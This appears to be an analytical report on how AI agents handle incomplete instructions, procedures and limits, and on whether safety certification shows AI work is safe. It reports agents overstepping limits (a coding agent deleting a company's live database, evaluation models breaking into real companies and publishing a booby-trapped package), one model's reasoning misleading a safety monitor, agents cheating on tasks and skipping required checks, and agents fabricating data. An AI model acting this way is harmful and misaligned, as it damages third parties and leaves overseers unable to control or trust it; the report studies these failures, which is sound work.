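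The power cut also delayed human drivers, but they did not need anyone's permission to move. Waymo's failure therefore looks more like bad capacity planning than a lack of judgement in the cars. The company's account supports this, though a count of signals passed successfully leaves out how many cars got stuck and for how long. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses Waymo's passenger service, said at the time that it was looking into the matter.

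Safety engineers often want a machine to stop and ask when it is uncertain. That is usually right in a factory, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction is itself a hazard. A human driver would know to pull over first.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it with a single command that took nine seconds. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing.

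The agent found that a credential didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it could also be used to delete anything. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

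PocketOS had given the agent safety rules. One prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. Any programmer would see that someone who wrote a rule against destroying code would also object to destroying the customer database. This is an example of Fuller's point about purpose, and here the literal reading led to a company losing its data.

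When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a fluent account of what caused its mistakes whether or not the account is correct. It does show that the model could connect the rules with the deletion when asked.

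Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, treat the incident as a case of an underspecified instruction. They argue that the user meant the work to stay in staging but the instruction didn't enforce that. This is partly right. On Crane's account, though, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and an instruction can't list every drastic step whoever carries it out might take. A human contractor who found the wrong credential would most likely have asked for the right one.

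Once the command was sent, nobody's judgement could prevent the loss, and a person who sent it with the same token would have lost the same data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The backups were in the same volume, and the most recent other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

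People have done similar damage without AI. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, deleted the live database while working late on a fault, and most of the backup methods weren't working. The engineer meant to clear a directory on one server but typed the command on another, whereas the PocketOS agent decided on its own to delete a volume and went looking for a key. Bad permissions and backups explain why the loss was so large, but not why the agent tried to delete the volume.

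Railway recovered the data, and its programming interface now also allows 48 hours to undo a deletion. Tom's Hardware read the company's post as admitting some of the blame. Offering undo only in the dashboard had made sense when the users were people and scripts. People using the dashboard click on the wrong thing and need an undo button, while scripts run commands that a programmer has already thought about. An agent improvises like a person but, like a script, uses the programming interface.

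Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) similarly notes that agents work faster than people and lack the same intuition. According to the company's documentation, a Railway command that deletes files from a volume will not run for an AI agent and "must be run by a human". Few requirements in management standards state so plainly who must carry them out.

Neither account is independent. Crane wrote in anger, before the data was restored, and had already contacted lawyers. Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. Although the two sides had strong reasons to contradict each other, they agree that the agent found a long-lived token and that the deletion took effect immediately.

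### Four security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. By August 2026, Anthropic had identified four incidents in which a model doing such an exercise broke into real organisations' systems.

The same outside firm, Irregular, had built all four exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to target. A human contestant wouldn't need to be told that the exercise didn't permit breaking into the systems of people who weren't part of it.

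The models went wrong in different ways.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company and, after about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, found a real one with almost the same name. Its reasoning described the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same mistake occurred in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours. It ran checks to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.
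- Claude Mythos 5 planned to win by publishing a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. To open an account it needed an email address, and for that it looked for a phone number and then for money to buy one. In the end it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
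- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, and then broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

### Was it only a misconfiguration?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the three incidents known at that point as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been told that nothing was real and had "arguably reasonably" believed it. By September, Anthropic also attributed the incidents to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted having relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

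The change is based on experiments with the records of the runs. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. At one point it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Adding more signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that possibility, but not much less likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

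Reminders of the limits lost their effect quickly. When researchers inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next step, but in 40% if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to keep doing what it has already been doing. People do this too, as the engineers who kept approving Challenger's damaged seals did for years. But a person would usually have had several chances to question the task before looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and Anthropic makes much the same point about a human participant in its July account.

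A second set of tests helps to separate the effects of the misconfiguration from those of the model. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, it switched on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A faulty connection setting can't explain those runs, but they involve the same model, and Mythos 5 seems unusually prone to harmful behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The simulation software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so all three figures are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

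The rival explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. A professional security tester might also assume that a client's live website was included, which is why testers work from a written list of permitted targets. Written limits also worked on this model. In replays, it took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. An experienced tester would ask who had given permission before starting. When researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of cases, but when they asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had.

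Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic used to review the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the claims about a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Two reviewers who start with different information can therefore still make the same mistake if one reads the other's justification.

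All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own models. The September findings are less flattering than the July ones, which is some reason to trust them. The company released the Mythos 5 record so that others can check its analysis. It has also agreed to give METR, an independent research organisation, access to its staff and records for a separate investigation.

The simplest remedy in the experiments was to tell the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Researchers replayed the research model's run with this instruction added. When they added it at the point where the model found that its target was gone, the model stopped within four steps every time. When they added it later, after the model's reasoning had turned to whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten steps in 40% of replays. The early version of Opus 4.6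 had a command for abandoning the task and tried to quit eight times, but the test software was misconfigured and the exercise continued.

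## What do AI agents do when an instruction leaves something out?

The PocketOS deletion is one case of an agent filling a gap badly. To measure how often this happens, researchers write a complete instruction, remove part of it and give both versions to the same agents.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting, counting the lines in a file and setting permissions on a shared directory. Each task had one complete version and six that left the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the limits (such as which records the agent may open) either ambiguous or missing. Five models tried every version three times in each of four harnesses, which made 20,160 runs. A harness is the software around a model that gives it context, tools and permissions.

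Huang and colleagues checked whether each agent finished the task and stayed within the limits. They always judged the agent against the complete instruction, even if it had seen a version with something missing.

| Version of the instruction | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
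| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the limits, agents finished about as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a limit in every run where they finished the task.

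Checking an agent's finished work may not reveal that it opened material that was off limits. In one task, agents had to write a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 12 of these reports, half with complete instructions and half with ambiguous limits. All 12 files were identical, although the agent had opened off-limits material in five of the 12 runs.

### How much of this follows from the design?

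A low score was likely from the start because nobody had told the agents about the limits they broke. In the complete version of the meeting task, the instructions prohibited the agent from calling tools that exposed protected profiles or validation packets, and the tools' descriptions warned that they exposed private information and weren't needed. The version with missing limits had neither the prohibition nor the warnings, and its instructions were to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A conscientious new employee given these instructions would probably have opened the validation packet too.

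Huang and colleagues didn't test people, so there is no human score to compare with the 4.7%. People might not score much higher on a task like this one. Comparing what people and agents do after opening the packet would be more informative. The packet contains credentials, and an employee who found them might close it and tell someone. The scoring counts opening the packet as the violation, whatever the agent does next, so it doesn't measure that difference.

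The version with ambiguous limits is a somewhat fairer test. In the meeting task, its instructions prohibited agents from retrieving anything that clearly contained credentials or secrets. But the tool descriptions now presented the packet as necessary to complete the submission, and an agent could reasonably have trusted those descriptions.

The results for missing goals have a similar problem. In the line-counting task, the version without a goal named the input file and listed some things not to do, but didn't ask for anything, so no reader could have known to count the lines. Stopping to ask what to do was sensible, but an agent that did so failed by that measure because it had not finished the task.

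The 98.7% for complete instructions should also be read with caution, because the agents could do their tasks without the forbidden tools. Rules are harder to follow when they get in the way. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which each task had clear rules and an intended way to solve it. All five models sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly banned.

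The drop from 98.7% to 4.7% therefore shows only that telling these agents about a limit worked well when the limit was easy to obey. The agents didn't work out the limit for themselves when nobody told them about it. A company whose employees all know to stay out of the payroll folder shouldn't assume that its agent knows this too.

### Guessing which object to change

A careful reader is more likely to spot what the instructions leave out in UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues. It has 69 tasks that come up in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. The tasks draw on documented incidents, including the GitLab deletion, and on known flaws and behaviour in the tools. Each task has 32 prompts, 2,208 in all, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object and how much damage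 a mistake could do. The correct action is the same in all 32. In the vaguest prompts, a phrase like "the old one" could refer to several objects, so the agent has to ask or guess.

According to the paper's abstract, agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of runs, meaning they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. These percentages exclude runs in which the agent did nothing. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

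Counting all runs, rather than only those in which the agent acted, also changes which agents look safest. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in 48%, so DeepSeek overstepped in 46.3% of all runs and Haiku in 27.0%. The rate across all runs matters more to someone whose servers are at risk.

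Agents did worst when the prompt didn't make clear which object to act on. When it identified one object exactly, 67.9% of their actions were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest descriptions, that share fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% of actions affected a wrong object. Vague wording about the action did less harm, because an agent could often work out what to do once it knew which object the user meant.

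Agents behaved almost the same when the stakes were higher. Half the prompts placed the operation on a contained system, and half on a shared or live one, where a mistake would affect other people and be impossible to undo. Agents acted in 65.5% of the low-stakes runs and 64.0% of the high-stakes runs. When they acted, they changed a wrong object in 37.3% of low-stakes runs and 37.6% of high-stakes runs. When people make incomplete procedures work, it is partly because they care what happens next, and these agents showed little sign of anything that served the same purpose.

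This was a fairly weak test of the effect of stakes, because only the wording of the prompt changed and the agents were working in test containers. Real signs of danger might have had more effect. The models were also small or older, and the researchers had switched off the confirmations that a company might require before each action.

The type of system mattered more than the stated stakes. Agents went beyond the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing or reassigning work items, but in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring. An agent that edits a shared rule to silence one alert may silence several others, whereas closing the wrong work item affects only that item.

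### When do agents ask?

In AM-Bench, agents asked for information or permission in 31.8% of runs when the instruction left out the goal and 4.9% when it left out the limits. A missing goal is hard to overlook because an agent can't get far without one, but an instruction without limits still reads as complete. People can overlook missing limits too, but employees usually have some idea of what their employer would object to.

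Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agents asked more often as the description of the object became vaguer, probably because they could identify several candidates and ask which one the user meant. High stakes indicate danger but don't identify which fact is missing. Haiku in Claude Code, the combination that asked most often, did so in 42.0% of low-stakes runs and 47.1% of high-stakes runs.

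The harness strongly affects how often agents ask, but the effect depends on the model. Across the incomplete versions in AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A company that changes its harness therefore has to test again, even if it keeps its model.

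In UnderSpecBench, the model Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. But the model overstepped about as often in both harnesses, in 32.6% of all runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. It took a correct, properly limited action less often in Codex, in 15.5% of runs compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. The model seems to have asked more in cases it would otherwise have handled correctly or abandoned, and to have kept guessing in the cases it got wrong. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

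It also matters when the agent gets the missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and then supplied it at set points, whether or not the agent had asked. In one set of tasks with a missing goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40% if the agent never got the information. It was 78% if the agent got it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths, when the agent had already built too much on a wrong assumption.

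Other kinds of information stayed useful for longer. Telling agents which data to use helped up to about halfway through the task, but at nine tenths of the way through it left them worse off than no answer (25% against 33%). In a set of software repairs, telling agents about a missing limit at nine tenths still raised success from 56% to 68%. An agent that learns of a limit late in a software repair can usually rewrite its code, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

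Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the instruction left out the goal, even the agents that asked usually asked too late for the answer to help much.

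Asking about everything would not solve the problem. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested an agent on 700 incomplete software tasks and found that the missing information cut its success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Questions helped, but beyond a certain number they often added nothing, and some were about details that a user couldn't be expected to know. A much smaller model trained specifically to ask questions did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

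People may also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily approve a harmful one, such as a request to delete the wrong branch.

### Following a written procedure

Company procedures are often longer than the short prompts in these experiments. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more than 1,800 tasks from ten fields, including aircraft inspection, patient registration and the classification of dangerous goods. A language model drafted the procedures for these tasks, and human experts checked them. The researchers then added irrelevant detail and ambiguity to some to imitate real documents. Two common agent designs had average success rates of 27% and 48%.

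The paper also includes part of a real clinic's procedure for registering patients. The procedure requires staff to verify the patient's insurance in two separate steps, but doesn't explain how, or why they have to do it twice. Clinic staff presumably know, but an agent that has only the document must work it out or make something up.

Scores have risen since 2025. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites success rates of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a larger version of the benchmark. In the paper's own tests, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 61% of tasks with the original procedures and 83% after the researchers rewrote them to name the exact tools, decision thresholds and exceptions. Gaps in the original procedures therefore caused many of the agent's failures. None of these three models is among the strongest current ones, which would probably score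 higher.

A correct answer doesn't prove that an agent followed the procedure. In one SOP-Bench procedure, for checking whether a business is what it claims to be, 31–49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs in which the agent used none of the prescribed verification tools. Across all the procedures Schabert and Peters analysed, the agent reached the right answer using fewer than half of the expected tools in 2.1–4.5% of runs. Giving the agent the procedure one step at a time nearly eliminated such runs.

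People also skip checks and sign the form anyway. An agent's shortcut is easier to detect because software can record every tool the agent uses, but somebody has to look at that record. An auditor who only compares the final answers with the correct ones will count every lucky guess as a success, even though the checks exist to catch the one business that looks genuine but isn't.

Following the procedure can also give the wrong result. Because of a fault in the barcode tool, an agent that faithfully followed SOP-Bench's warehouse procedure would get 41% of cases wrong. Schabert and Peters found the fault and left the procedure out of their results. A warehouse worker with the package in hand could have compared the label with the order.

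*MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks that came with procedural manuals, and none followed the procedures very reliably. The weaker models tended to change a record before reading anything.

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports the best results for a recent model. In June 2026, the researchers repeated a 2024 test of 690 office tasks, and Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of them. It caused unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks (about 13), compared with 26% for GPT-4 in the original test. The benchmark and the software around the models had changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for those changes to explain all of it. The models that finished the most tasks also did the least harm. However, the researchers note that frontier models still make some basic mistakes that occasionally do irreversible harm.

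### How often do agents cheat?

An instruction can state the goal clearly but leave out which ways of reaching it are unacceptable. When an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly, researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" without necessarily meaning that the model intends to deceive.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

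According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A company choosing between models could expect about eight cases of cheating if it gave 1,000 such tasks to GPT-6.2 Astra, and more than 600 if it gave them to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates on real tasks may differ because those tasks won't have the same mix of temptations. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a sensible person would have known that each shortcut was unacceptable.

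AI agents may be more likely to cheat after seeing others cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents knew that their work would be accepted if it passed certain visible tests, and they could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

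The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". This resembles the practical drift that Snook described among people, though people usually take months to drift and these agents needed one example. If a company's old maintenance records contain shortcuts, an agent that reads them to learn the job may learn the shortcuts too.

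### Newer models and human workers

Of these studies, only Gray Swan's covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November 2026. *WorkBench Revisited* covers Claude Fable 5, a slightly earlier model. The experiments that deliberately removed information used older or smaller models, with GPT-5.6 Sol among the most recent. The evidence on the newest models is therefore mostly about whether they finish tasks and how often they cheat, and much less about whether they notice that a limit is missing.

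More capable models may well be better at guessing what a user would object to, since accidental harm on WorkBench fell as models improved. But in AM-Bench, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five models tested when instructions were complete and the lowest, on average, when they were incomplete. Some of those failures may have been the right choice, because the benchmark counts an agent as having failed if it stops when unsure. Even a very capable agent can't discover a limit if nothing in its surroundings points to it.

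Direct comparisons with people are rare. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired professionals with four agent systems on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents took 88.3% less time and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some made up data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't read the files they were given, so they found and used different ones. A person can do this too, but most would mention that the file wouldn't open. The agents were from 2025, and the tasks tested general office skills, not whether people or agents follow a procedure more closely.

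None of these experiments had agents and people carry out the same procedure, so they don't show that agents follow procedures more reliably than people. Agents are most likely to have the advantage in clerical work such as document control, but they aren't perfectly consistent. Given complete instructions in AM-Bench, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 85.0% of cases, but in all three in only 67.0%.

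## Does a certificate of good process show that AI work is safe?

A customer who buys the valve for the storage tank will probably never learn how often the manufacturer's AI agent guesses or skips a step. The customer sees a certificate, usually a process-based one, which shows that the company follows a prescribed process but not that its product is safe. Outcome evidence, such as tests, proofs and operating records, directly concerns what the product does.

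Standards rely on process largely because evidence about outcomes is hard to get. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety-related software, explains that engineers can't use statistics or testing to show that failure rates are as low as they need to be. Partly for that reason, most requirements for software concern how people develop it rather than the properties of the finished program.

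### From a good process to a safe product

Whether the certificate's holder makes valves or AI models, the reasoning is the same:

1. The company follows the process in the standard.
2. Competent people carry out the process.
3. Careful work by competent people leaves few faults in the product.
4. A product with few faults rarely hurts anyone.

An auditor checks the first step directly and the second mainly through training records. The third is a generalisation from earlier products. The fourth can fail even if the other three hold, because software can meet its specification exactly and still let a tank overflow. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, cites some evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in carrying them out.

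Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express part of this reasoning as probabilities. Meeting a standard gives an assessor some confidence that the software has no faults at all, and the assessor uses that confidence to make a cautious prediction about how it will run. Suppose the software has no faults with probability q, and otherwise fails with probability f each time it has to act. Its chance of acting correctly n times in a row is then:

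q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second part shrinks as n grows but never falls below zero, so if q is 0.95, the software has at least a 95% chance of never failing, however long it runs. No test could establish that, because no test runs forever. An assessor therefore needs another source for the 0.95, most obviously experience with earlier software that people wrote to the same standard. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to find out whether the theory holds.

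### A safety case that nobody thought about

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe, a danger that designers had introduced decades earlier. British rules from 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, and the Nimrod's was finished the year before the fire.

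Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the government and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave the impression that the job was complete. The fire hazard was in both groups. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. The defence ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

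In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had earlier made the same complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

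Professionals working for large engineering organisations produced the Nimrod safety case, so the second step of the reasoning can fail even when no AI is involved. An AI agent might have done parts of the job better. It would have read BAE's reports, and a ten-line script could have counted the open hazards before the handover meeting. But neither reading the reports nor counting the hazards would have settled whether the fire hazard was tolerable. That required an understanding of the aircraft, and nobody asked the crews and mechanics who had it.

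Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended shorter ones, written in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would stop setting out to prove the equipment safe. The MAA's *MASSC*, the British military's manual on safety cases, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still describes practice across industries as mixed.

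In a review of a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that criticises safety cases, Wilkinson objects that it gives the Nimrod disaster too much weight, and that published data from places such as the North Sea don't support her doubts about safety cases for offshore oil and gas. The objection is fair, because one disaster shows how a safety case can fail, but not how often that happens or how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

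### Do the standards themselves work?

Graydon and Holloway don't think the evidence supports the common view that standards explain aviation software's excellent safety record. Developers who take great care might both follow the standard and write safe software, in which case their care, rather than the standard, would explain the record. The Nimrod Review similarly said that the Nimrod safety case lacked "proper skill, care and attention".

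Researchers would find it hard to separate the two explanations because accidents are too rare to count, some assessors are stricter than others, and companies don't like to release their fault records. The requirements in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, concern things like whether someone reviewed the specification and how much of the code the tests covered. None of them directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether it is correct. Several people at a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014 thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared.

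Graydon and Holloway say that too little is known to claim either that the standards work or that they don't. They worry that if nobody knows why a standard works, a change that looks harmless could remove whatever was keeping people safe. Replacing the developers with AI agents is a far bigger change than most.

The sociologist John Downer explains aviation's record differently. In *Trust and Technology* (2010), he argues that regulators can't examine an airliner in enough detail to judge it, so they judge the people who know it. The FAA authorises engineers employed by the manufacturer to carry out many of the checks on its behalf, and much depends on whether the agency has chosen trustworthy ones. Even tests that look objective need expert judgement. To certify an engine, a manufacturer fires dead birds into it while it runs, and experts must decide how many birds to use, how heavy they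 should be and whether the result is a good guide to what a real flock would do.

Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), argues that no test could demonstrate reliability as high as that of modern airliners. Engineers achieved it by changing designs slowly and learning from decades of flights and crashes. If Downer is right, an aviation certificate is credible because of a long history and a network of people who know whom to trust, neither of which the certificate mentions. A regulator who knows an engineer's past work has some idea how far to trust the engineer's signature. It is much harder to judge an agent this way. Relying on such knowledge can also fail with people, as the 737 MAX shows.

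Nobody knows how competent certifiers need to be. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether standards that set goals demand more competence from regulators than standards that prescribe steps.

Safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan question how much of what organisations do for safety has any effect on it. Their 2019 paper, *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguishes activities done in the name of safety, such as audits, risk assessments and meetings, from the prevention of injuries. At the storage tank, filling in the valve-test form is safety work, but pulling the rag out of the sensor housing prevents the overflow. Because safety work also reassures managers and satisfies customers and regulators, an organisation can keep doing it for years without learning whether it prevents injuries.

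Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* describes something similar, in which demonstrating safety is starting to become separate from achieving it. British law requires companies to reduce risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", and people increasingly take this to mean as low as the regulator will permit.

### Certified workplaces have fewer injuries

The best evidence that certification does improve safety concerns OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard on which ISO 45001 is based. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual American workplaces. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. The study included roughly 300 certified workplaces,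 according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*.

A certified company has to have certain processes, but it doesn't have to achieve any particular level of safety, as the certification body LRQA makes clear in its presentation *The Future in Focus*.

Simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have exaggerated the benefit of certification, because workplaces that sought it already had fewer injuries than similar ones. To account for this, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about as likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in each group.

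Invented figures can illustrate the second comparison. Suppose injuries at uncertified plants fall from 5.0 to 4.5 a year per 100 workers, a drop of 10%. Certified plants start at 4.0, so without the certificate they would be expected to fall to 3.6. If they reach 2.9 instead, the certificate's estimated effect is the further drop from 3.6 to 2.9, or about 20%. This estimate excludes both the certified plants' better starting point and the general decline.

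The method can't rule out every other explanation. A plant might seek certification in the same year that it hires a good safety manager, and the manager's effect would then be attributed to the certificate. The injury figures also come from employers. A certified plant might record minor injuries more faithfully, which would hide some of the benefit, or it might feel more pressure to keep its reported injuries low.

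Evidence on the newer standard, ISO 45001, is weaker. *Enhancing OSH Performance* compared 100 organisations and found lower injury rates and fewer deaths among those with certificates. But a comparison like this can't show whether the standard made them safer or safer organisations wanted the certificate.

A 20% reduction is large for something that consists mostly of procedures and audits, and it is evidence against the view that safety work is only for show. But it is an average across ordinary workplace injuries and illnesses. It doesn't show that certified plants have fewer explosions, which are too rare to measure in 300 workplaces, and it has no direct bearing on software standards.

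### When agents carry out the process

Inge (2023), in *Can software engineering methods give us better software safety standards?*, suggests that standards are, loosely speaking, software that runs on an organisation instead of a computer. A programmer who moved a safety program to a completely different computer would test it again. The injury study covers years when people carried out the standard, but nobody has repeated it for workplaces where agents do much of the work.

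Whether a safety standard still has the same benefits when AI agents do the work depends on what produced those benefits. Graydon and Holloway list several things people might mean when they say a standard works, and agents affect each differently.

A standard can act as a series of filters, with each review or test catching some of the faults that earlier ones missed. These filters should also catch some of an AI agent's faults, provided the reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same ones the agent does.

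A standard can also steer developers away from particular mistakes. This is less likely to help with AI agents, because committees chose which mistakes to target from experience with people. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in a program, which may have helped people who wrote in assembly language but makes no sense in most newer languages.

Standards may promote competence as well, by teaching developers good practice or by keeping out companies that can't meet the requirements. Agents could make standards less effective at keeping companies out. Writing the procedures and records needed for a certificate used to take months, and some careless companies presumably gave up, but an agent can produce most of those documents in a day.

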